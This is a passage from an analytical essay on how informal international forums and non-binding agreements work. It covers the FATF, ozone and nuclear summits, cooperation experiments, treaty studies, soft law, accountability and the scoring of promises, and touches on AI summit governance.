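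Setting a date for review worked well for nuclear material, where governments had kept most of their 2010 pledges by the next summit. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, in Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), likewise credits Helsinki's success on human rights to its regular review conferences. But the Helsinki signatories agreed on no new military measures at their scheduled 1977 meeting in Belgrade, and the arrests of Soviet monitors continued for years.

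Work on nuclear security slowed once the summits ended, whereas the FATF and the OECD's Global Forum have kept reviewing governments. This suggests that a forum needs a permanent body to track what governments do. Tracking may not be enough, however, since the International Energy Agency and the OECD have also kept estimating fuel subsidies, and governments still have no common rule for ending them.

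Someone must also be able to turn a promise into law. South Africa's Treasury could quickly draft the laws that the FATF's evaluators wanted, and the US Environmental Protection Agency already had the power to regulate CFCs. This ability does not guarantee a law, since Britain's government normally controls Parliament but has not passed a frontier AI law.

The evidence is strongest for the remaining condition, a penalty from outside the forum. Tax havens agreed to exchange tax information automatically only after American law exposed their banks to penalties. The nuclear summits are a counterexample, because governments shipped out uranium without being threatened.

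Eight cases are too few to rank these conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table has only nine rows. The cases are also not independent, because the United States pressed hard for the results on ozone, money laundering, nuclear material and bank secrecy. American interest may explain those results as much as the design of the forums does. The forums also differ in age, and in 1978, after Belgrade, the Helsinki process might have looked as unproductive as the talks between the United States and China do now.

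The larger problem is that these forums are the ones people remember. Most summit communiqués lead to nothing, and historians don't study them. A fair sample would include more failures like the force-reduction talks that ran alongside the Helsinki process.

### Talk and review in the laboratory

Experimenters can change one condition while holding the others constant, which historians cannot do. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation in games where each player gains by leaving cooperation to others. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a typical participant who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger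 in larger groups. Whether people talked before or during the game made no significant difference.

Experiments favour meeting in person over exchanging documents, but the reason talk works makes it less useful to governments. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. The paper attributes roughly 74% of the gain, or 41 points, to players' ability to judge how cooperative their partner was and act on it. That leaves about 15 points for everything else, including promises. The students in the experiment were judging the person who would make the choice, whereas a diplomat may be sincere and still lose the argument at home, as American negotiators on ozone nearly did in 1987. Talks should therefore build more trust when the people in the room control the decision.

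*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) came closer to the conditions of a summit, with a game modelled on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which countries choose their own contributions and others review them. The experiment put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five and gave each student five chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen worth €1 each. Players could keep a chip or contribute it, which gave every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100 chips.

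Beyond 50 chips, each €1 chip contributed saved each player an expected 40 cents and paid each player 5 cents, so it was worth €2.25 to the group but only 45 cents to the player who gave it up. Each player finished with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything. Both figures include €19 that the players could not spend on chips. Even a player who trusted the others completely gained by keeping the €1 chips, as in the two-player example where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

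The players chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. Everyone could see every figure, and no promise was binding. In three of the four versions they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's pay.

| Version | Rise in proposed target, out of 100 chips | Effect on contributions |
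|---|---|---|
| No review | Average proposal of 79 | |
| Review of pledges | About 13 | Not statistically significant |
| Review midway | About 6, not statistically significant | Not statistically significant |
| Review at the end | About 13 | 19% higher, borderline |

In every version of the game, the average pledge was lower than the average target, and the average contribution was lower still. Review mainly raised what players said they would do. The average chance of the €20 loss was 62% with a review at the end, compared with 84% without review, but a difference in contributions at least that large would appear about one time in nine even if review had no effect.

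In an early review, when players had only pledges to judge, bigger pledges earned better grades. Once players could see all the contributions, bigger pledges earned worse grades, because people who pledged a lot often fell short. Free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg define as players giving five chips or fewer in the first stage, did great damage because the other players reacted by contributing less in the second stage. The eleven most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six groups that were certain to lose the €20 averaged 1.66 each.

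Governments face a harder problem than the students did, because their pledges come in different units and outsiders cannot see everything they do. But the students played the real game only once and were identified by letters, so a bad grade had no later consequences. Ministers who will meet the same colleagues in two years have more reason to care about a bad grade.

The laboratory evidence on penalties is clearer. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, reports that punishments raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, but the difference was not statistically significant. Centralising the incentives made them no more effective. That finding is encouraging for informal forums, which have no central authority and must rely on banks, customers or individual governments to impose penalties.

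### Treaties often disappoint as well

Informal forums may be less weak beside treaties than they seem, because many treaties have not achieved much. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral et al., 2022) reviews the quantitative research on treaties among more than two countries. Steven Hoffman told Nautilus that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 had enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

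*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefit. Studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child associated it with worse human-rights practices and more child labour. The summary suggests that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

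Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. The forums in the table suggest that transparency works when somebody can act on what it reveals, which may explain the apparent conflict with the case for reviews and published records. Banks can act on the FATF's list, whereas nobody has much use for a G20 review of another country's fuel subsidies.

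The review also found that treaties had their largest effects at signing, much smaller effects at ratification, and none when they entered into legal force. Hoffman concludes that treaties work through socialisation, meaning that officials absorb shared expectations as they negotiate. If so, an informal forum could provide much of the benefit without legal force. But governments also tend to sign when they have already decided to act, which would produce the same pattern without any socialisation.

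The findings call for caution because the study converted every result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect measured precisely can therefore score as high as a large one measured roughly. Some treaties may also show no effect because researchers have studied them badly or hardly at all.

### Why high compliance may be a bad sign

A nuclear summit could succeed without penalties partly because shipping out a small stock of uranium is cheap and a government has to do it only once. Publishing an AI safety framework costs even less. Tax havens, by contrast, lost a line of business when they gave up bank secrecy.

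*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a general account of this difference. It responds to scholars it calls the managerial school, who had found that states usually comply with regulatory treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. These scholars traced most breaches to unclear wording, weak administration or unforeseen events, and recommended advice, money and openness instead of punishment.

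Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt the conclusion others draw from it. They imagine a school board member who has cut her district's music budget and wants to know whether the cut mattered. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a better-funded one, finds no difference and decides that orchestras do not need rehearsals. But orchestras with little time to rehearse may choose easier music. Governments choose their treaties in the same way, so few breaches may only mean that they promised little.

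They measure difficulty by depth, the extent to which an agreement makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but the gain from cheating grows faster. In one of their models, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish a breach by returning to that rate. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

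Two arms agreements fit the argument. Both superpowers followed SALT II for years without ratifying it, but it allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and the parties broke it repeatedly. It let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions weighed close to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. In trade, when governments agreed to deeper cuts in barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation.

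Bank secrecy followed the same pattern. A vague threat was enough to produce the shallow treaties of 2009, but automatic exchange needed a much larger penalty. The FATF's results also fit, because nearly every state has passed a law, which is the easy part, while enforcement remains poor.

The argument is less convincing about ozone. Downs and colleagues cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol did little more than write down cuts that polluters were ready to make anyway, and they add that most reductions came before ratification. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a research review, similarly notes that some analysts call the problem "benign" for the European Community, meaning that governments' interests mostly coincided. But the Community accepted a much deeper cut in 1987 than it had wanted, and DuPont agreed to give up CFCs only after governments had signed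 the Protocol, though by then it also had new evidence of ozone loss. A cut made before a treaty is in force may still be a response to it.

The depth of the treaty on conventional forces is almost impossible to judge, because that would require knowing what the Soviet Union would have done without it, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Downs and colleagues concede this, and it exposes a weakness in their theory, because anyone can call a successful agreement shallow afterwards when nobody can observe the world without it. The military rules agreed in Stockholm in 1986 are also a partial exception to the theory. Governments accepted much stricter duties in return for inspections, which made breaches more likely to be caught but created no new penalty for them.

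A shallow promise may still be worth making, because it can record what the parties already accept and they can strengthen it later, as the ozone negotiators did within three years.

### When a soft text blocks a hard one

Many scholars treat non-binding texts as an early stage of law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, describe three routes to stronger cooperation that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal identified. A general treaty can gain detail, as the Vienna Convention did when governments added the Montreal Protocol. An agreement among a few states can gain members. A non-binding text can lead to binding commitments, and the first military notices at Helsinki may have helped to do this.

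Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also use soft law to weaken rules they dislike. States and companies unhappy with one agreement, they point out, promote another that confuses or undermines it. This is most likely when powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs of a policy and when several forums deal with the same subject, so that each side can choose the one that favours it.

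Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. American officials preferred the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules required scientific grounds for import restrictions. European officials promoted a protocol on biosafety that allowed more precaution. Its drafters could not settle which agreement prevailed, so one clause in the preamble preserved rights under existing agreements and another denied that the protocol was subordinate to them. A European representative said the two clauses "cancel each other out".

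The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets voluntary food standards, suffered most from the dispute. Food-safety specialists had run it as something like a private club, whose members could ignore standards that did not suit them. Then the WTO's 1995 food-safety agreement gave Codex standards legal weight by presuming that countries that followed them complied with WTO law. That year the United States forced a secret ballot on standards for growth hormones in beef and won by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. It then used the result in a WTO complaint against a European ban. Delegations began to include more diplomats and trade officials, whose number on one Codex committee rose from ten in 1992 to 41 in 2001. Bargaining often replaced technical discussion, and the talks on modified food reached deadlock.

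The European Union has similarly linked its voluntary Code of Practice to the binding AI Act. The link makes the code more effective, but also gives companies and governments a stronger reason to fight over every revision.

The White House accord with six AI companies could lead to binding rules or help displace them. If Congress overrode California's statute, as the White House has recommended, and left only the accord, a voluntary text would have helped remove a binding law. On Shaffer and Pollack's account, the result depends less on the wording than on whether the people with power want the same rules.

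### Choices before, during and after a meeting

Organisers first have to weigh the ease of agreement in a small group against the wider reach of a large one. The treaty review found that larger negotiating forums tended to go with weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators dilute a text until everyone can accept it. But outsiders resent rules they had no part in writing, as the FATF learned from its first blacklist. One compromise is for a small group to write the text and leave it open to others, as the signatories of the Dutch-sponsored nuclear security pledge did, though latecomers must then accept the text as it stands.

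Organisers can also arrange what will follow the forum before they invite anyone. The ozone workshops were useful largely because governments had already planned a negotiation with a target year. A target date forces officials to prepare, but it can also favour the side more willing to leave without an agreement. Research comparing the proposals, like the Leesburg papers, is worth commissioning at this stage, although it takes months and participants may disagree over who should do it.

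Participants need privacy to try out ideas during the meeting and a public text they can be held to afterward. The Leesburg report left most remarks unattributed, which suited a workshop that made no commitments. The American and Chinese leaders' talk in Shenzhen was also private, but there was no joint text, so it is unclear exactly what they agreed on military AI. It makes sense to talk privately first and publish numerical commitments at the end. The drawback is that the public and most legislators see the choices only after governments have made them.

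Organisers must also choose between a common text, which consensus tends to weaken, and separate national pledges, which let the countries that matter most promise nothing. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, one or two players who promised nothing were usually enough to ruin a group's chances of success. National pledges therefore work better for tasks where each contribution is useful by itself, such as removing a stock of uranium, than for tasks that fail if one major party stays out.

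According to Bodansky, whether to make a promise binding depends on how ambitious it is, how many states join and how far they comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of ten countries would join a treaty, each promising to cut pollution by 10 units and delivering 90% of that, for a total of 45 units. If nine would join a non-binding pledge of 12 units each and deliver half, the total would be 54. If they delivered only a third, it would be 36 and the treaty would be better. Bodansky adds that researchers have no definitive answer on how much legal form matters, because they can't vary it while holding everything else constant. Guzman and Meyer note that a non-binding text is enough when nobody gains by departing from a rule that others follow. A shared format for reporting bank accounts or AI test results comes close to that situation.

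In a laboratory experiment, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that starting with easier cooperation did not build greater trust (*Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*). Negotiators often begin with easy subjects in the hope of building trust for harder ones. Easy subjects may still be worth settling for their own sake, but organisers should not devote a forum's most productive years to them.

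The review after the meeting should cover what members did, because reviewing only their pledges rewards them for making large ones. The organisers also have to decide who will keep the record. A rotating host costs less than a standing body but may lose interest, as the French hosts did with the Seoul deadline. A standing body can gain influence because, as Guzman and Meyer explain, it can develop rules by interpreting them, without asking every state to consent again. Governments that want stricter rules see this as an advantage, while others see it as a reason not to create such a body.

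The last choice is when to attach a penalty. If it comes too late, members have little reason to do anything difficult, but if it comes too early, they send lawyers to what should have been a technical discussion, as happened at Codex. The FATF and the G20 had each had an agreed standard for years before they threatened anyone for failing to meet it.

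## Who holds an informal forum to account

Outside penalties made several of these promises effective, but those who imposed them were seldom acting for the people affected. A bank that closes accounts in a grey-listed country answers to its regulator and shareholders, not to the families who can no longer receive money from abroad. A forum's rules can therefore be enforced without anyone holding the forum to account.

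Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met those standards, and impose sanctions if they have not. The people involved must also generally accept the standards and the judge's authority as legitimate. Pressure alone does not meet this definition. The 2010 US law on foreign bank accounts changed how tax havens behaved, but none had accepted Congress's authority to judge them. The FATF's review of a member government comes closer to accountability, because the government accepted the standard and the review in advance.

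Grant and Keohane describe two competing models of who should have the right to hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, it is those who gave them their power, and in the participation model, it is those affected by their decisions. In a democracy these are largely the same people, because voters choose the government and live under its laws, but internationally they often differ. The World Bank, for example, cannot easily satisfy both the US Treasury Secretary and the poor people its loans affect.

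Neither model fits a forum well. A G7 leader answers to voters at home, who may accept a rule whose burdens fall on foreigners. But if everyone affected by a decision were entitled to a say, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at meetings of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Grant and Keohane conclude that no global public exists that could act as an electorate, and look for more modest mechanisms. They identify seven, some of which apply to informal forums better than others.

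| Mechanism | Who holds whom to account | Cost of falling short | Nearest example among these forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors, their own officials | Career prospects | Officials preparing their leaders' nuclear pledges |
| Supervisory | States, an international organisation | Limits on its powers, loss of office | Almost none, since few of the forums had an organisation to supervise |
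| Fiscal | Funders, the body they fund | Budget cuts | Donors to the IAEA's nuclear security fund |
| Legal | Courts, officials and agencies | Anything from lost authority to criminal penalties | Only where a legislature had made the promise law, as in California |
| Market | Investors and consumers, firms and governments | Dearer capital, lost custom | Banks' treatment of grey-listed countries |
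| Peer | Similar bodies, one another | Loss of cooperation | FATF evaluations |
| Reputational | Peers and the public, anyone | Prestige | Criticism of xAI for passing its own published threshold |

Grant and Keohane rate the constraints on networks of officials from different governments as "quite weak". It is often unclear who gave such a network its powers, and the public seldom knows what it is doing. Members with different interests may restrain one another, but members with shared interests can end up colluding against outsiders. By contrast, states supervise the World Bank closely and control its funds, although critics often call it unaccountable. Most of these controls do not apply to an informal forum with no charter, staff or budget.

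### Governments and people who were not invited

Inviting more participants only partly addresses the kind of resentment that the FATF's first blacklist caused. Palosaari (2025), in *The phantom menace*, points out that small island states, among those most exposed to climate change, were not in the room when the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai adopted its final decisions. They had the same formal rights as every other member.

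The AI summits have opened up in a similarly limited way. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but rarely let them help set the agenda. In New Delhi the Indian government created working groups and put civil society sessions on the main programme, and one side event drew more than 400 experts. But civil society groups could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues are not neutral, because they work for organisations that want more influence. However, anyone can check their point that no set procedure carries outsiders' contributions into the final text.

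### Legislatures that hear about it afterwards

Most democracies ask parliament to approve important treaties, but a government can usually conclude a non-binding text alone. To find out how often this happens in the United States, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built two databases for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). Together they contain more than 3,000 agreements from about three decades. One covers over 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The other covers formal agreements, many of which the government had never published. The researchers sent freedom-of-information requests to 23 federal agencies and departments and sued three departments. They do not claim the databases are complete, and they left out oral understandings and exchanges of letters.

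Binding agreements were meanwhile becoming rarer. The Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and the Obama administration sent about five a year. The first Trump administration sent five in total in its first three and a half years. John Kerry, Obama's Secretary of State, told a House committee that the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

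Officials gave Bradley and colleagues several reasons for using non-binding texts besides avoiding Congress. An environmental official preferred them because her agency might lose the funding to carry out a promise. A nuclear regulator said that her counterparts in Canada, Australia and India could not sign anything stronger without going to a higher level of government. An antitrust official called non-binding memoranda "trust-building exercises". His division used them with countries such as China and India and might later replace them with binding agreements. These reasons are respectable, but Congress had no say in any of these cases.

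Scrutiny was light even within the government. An official at the Federal Trade Commission said that the State Department typically reviewed a draft in a single email, in which it might ask the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

Non-binding texts can affect people who had no vote on them. In a case against the oil company Shell, the District Court of The Hague used the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights to interpret an unwritten duty of care in Dutch law. An appeal court set aside the order against Shell in 2024, although it agreed that the company had a duty to limit its emissions. Palosaari thinks courts turn to such texts because they must decide cases even when the law is vague. He warns of "backdoor law" that no parliament has examined.

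Congress changed the American rules on disclosing international agreements in a law passed in December 2022 and effective from September 2023. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *Congress Mandates Sweeping Transparency Reforms for International Agreements*, called it the most important transparency reform for binding agreements in half a century and the first to include non-binding ones. The executive must now report a non-binding agreement to Congress and publish it if the agreement could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks in writing.

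The law exempts agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which probably include many that Congress would most want to see. The executive branch also makes the first judgement about which agreements are significant. The law covers only international agreements, so it does not apply to the White House accord with six American companies. An oral understanding, such as the one on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, may leave no text to report.

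Other parliaments have had mixed success. Opponents of the Global Compact for Migration, a non-binding UN text of 2018, campaigned against it as a treaty in disguise, and the parliaments of Germany and Estonia debated and voted on it. Finland's government did not inform its parliament until 5 June, when negotiators were finalising the last revision before the final draft, and the parliament issued no statement.

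### The International Law Commission's definition

Governments sometimes disagree about whether they have made a binding promise. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In the 1990s the United States treated certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain as binding, but those countries did not. When the parties disagree about this, a parliament can't tell whether it should have been consulted.

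The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to clarify and develop international law, is working on this problem. It took up the subject in 2023, according to the United Nations, and appointed Mathias Forteau to lead the work. The research centre ICLRC explains that the UN's funding crisis shortened the Commission's 2025 session, so members considered his second and third reports together in 2026.

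In May 2026 the Commission's drafting committee provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. Its chair, Fife (2026), presented them to the Commission on 5 June in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* and recommended that it provisionally adopt them. The drafts cover written agreements between states, between international organisations, or between states and international organisations. Such an agreement is non-binding if it does not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law, which depends on what the participants intended. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" evidence, but other provisions could contradict it. Some members wanted such a clause to create a legal presumption, and others objected that this would let governments freely disguise a treaty.

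If a text has no such clause, readers must weigh several indicators together. The committee left the list of indicators, the hardest part, for a later session. The Commission's report on its 2026 session then went to the General Assembly's legal committee, where governments can comment on it (United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission*).

The drafts should help officials write clearer texts, but they will do little for parliaments. The committee describes its work as non-prescriptive, and one conclusion leaves each state's internal procedures alone. The committee also deliberately excluded private entities, so the Seoul commitments and the White House accord fall outside the project, and the Paris Declaration, which both governments and companies signed, does not fit the definition well.

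### Participants who judge themselves

Companies often help write the standards they will be judged by because they know the subject best, and the signatories of the White House accord will do so too. Forums cannot rely on investors to correct a lenient standard because, as Grant and Keohane note, shareholders have little reason to object to conduct that profits the firm at outsiders' expense. Companies with a brand to protect are more exposed to public pressure. In the 1990s, campaigners hurt Nike over conditions at its contractors' factories, although it had not necessarily broken any law.

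Critics make mistakes too. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink an oil installation, the Brent Spar, with 5,000 tons of oil on board. After a campaign that damaged Shell's reputation, Greenpeace admitted its figure was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's estimate. A company can fairly ask that someone other than a campaigner check its record, though the public has just as much right to ask that the company not do it alone.

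Governments have the same conflict of interest when they report their own progress, as they did at the nuclear summits. Their reports can mislead without anyone lying, because an official who has kept three of five promises will naturally write mostly about those three.

Closed discussion makes these problems harder to detect, but it can also help negotiators reach agreement. Palosaari, who favours more democratic decision-making, accepts that negotiators are readier to give up a position for a better argument behind closed doors. In public they may hold to the positions their supporters expect, and talks can collapse. He suggests that ministers regularly discuss their positions with a parliamentary committee before and during negotiations. Members of parliament could also attend talks as observers. He prefers this to making them full members of a delegation, because legislators who negotiate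 may adopt the negotiators' secrecy and stop being critics. Some meetings would still exclude observers, and governments could exploit that.

### How researchers score promises

Two research groups at the University of Toronto score how well G7 and G20 members keep selected summit promises. For each promise, a member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. The groups average the scores.

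If 12 of 20 members score +1, five score 0 and three score −1, the total is 12 − 3 = 9 and the average is 9/20 = 0.45. To convert the average to a percentage, the researcher adds 1 and divides by 2, which gives 72.5%. Only 60% of the members fully kept the promise, so 72.5% is not the share that did. Nine members with +1 and eleven with 0 would also produce 72.5%, even though none of them failed outright. If every member only partly kept the promise, the score would be 50%.

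The published averages for both forums have generally been well above 50%, but the mix of promises affects them as much as the members' effort does. Suppose that easy promises average 95% and hard ones 55%. A summit with equal numbers of each scores 75%. If the next summit has three easy promises for every hard one, it scores 85%, although no government has become more reliable. Scoring from one summit to the next also favours tasks that a government can finish within a year.

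A useful scorecard would therefore start by rating the promise itself. The three promises below are invented. Each can earn one point for making every member responsible, one for defining the action, one for setting a date and one if the evidence would be public.

| Model promise | Who | What | When | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will strengthen oversight of advanced AI, as appropriate." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
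| "Each member will adopt rules on reporting serious AI incidents by 31 December 2027." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "By 31 December 2027 each member will have in force a law obliging developers to tell its regulator within 72 hours if their AI agent enters a computer system without permission." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The first promise would probably earn the best compliance scores, because almost any speech or new committee could count as strengthening oversight. Fair-minded scorers could disagree about the second, since a government might adopt voluntary rules or define "serious" so narrowly that nothing qualifies. Anyone can check the third by looking up the law, though outsiders can't see whether developers obey it. A government that failed to get such a law through parliament would receive −1, while one that had promised only to "strengthen oversight" could receive +1 for doing much less.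 Publishing the two scores side by side would show that difference.

### What the remedies cost and how they have worked

The cheapest remedy is a public register of promises, which would need a small staff to record the exact wording, signatories, deadlines and any later changes. Its main weakness is incomplete reporting. A study based on Mexican records, cited by Bradley and colleagues, found 1,832 agreements between American and Mexican authorities from 2000 to 2021. More than 300 were with the US federal government, but only 67 of the total had reached Congress under the older reporting law. American officials may have considered many of the others non-binding. To address such gaps, the 2022 law requires the head of Congress's audit office to check the State Department's reporting at least every three years. For the AI summits, the non-profit Partnership on AI has promised to track past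 and future commitments (Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*), but it has no power to demand an answer.

Independent assessors cost much more because they need expertise, time and access. But they have the best record, provided governments agree in advance to admit them, as they did for the FATF's evaluations and the Stockholm inspections. Voluntary reviews, such as the G20's on fuel subsidies, have achieved less. An assessor is only partly independent if the host government or the reviewed company appoints and pays them. A forum can reduce this problem by having members pay into a common fund and letting someone other than the reviewed party choose the assessor.

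Adding a date on which a promise lapses unless members renew it takes almost no effort. Without one, old texts can survive because nobody has decided to end them. In the early 1900s William Howard Taft, then Secretary of War, described an agreement on jurisdiction at the Panama Canal as temporary and "revocable at will", yet later administrations kept observing it. The closest precedent among these forums is the FATF's renewable mandate, but it applied to the whole forum, and there is much less evidence about end dates for individual promises. A government or company that regrets a difficult commitment could wait for it to expire, which would look better than breaking it. The rule would suit technical standards that soon go out of date, provided the register names everyone who declined to renew, but it would suit promises of restraint much less well.

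Inviting outsiders adds travel expenses and makes discussion somewhat less frank, and its value depends on what the outsiders are allowed to do. Environmental groups and journalists attended the Leesburg ozone workshop, and the discussion was still useful. Large numbers are more of a problem because, as Palosaari notes, discussion soon turns into speech-making. Outsiders would gain more influence from a right to propose agenda items and publish a reply beside each member's progress report than from a place in the audience, and negotiators could still talk privately.

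These remedies work better together, because outsiders can use the register and the assessors' findings to challenge a member's own account. None of them includes a penalty, and penalties are hardest to impose on the most powerful states, which depend least on others for money or approval.
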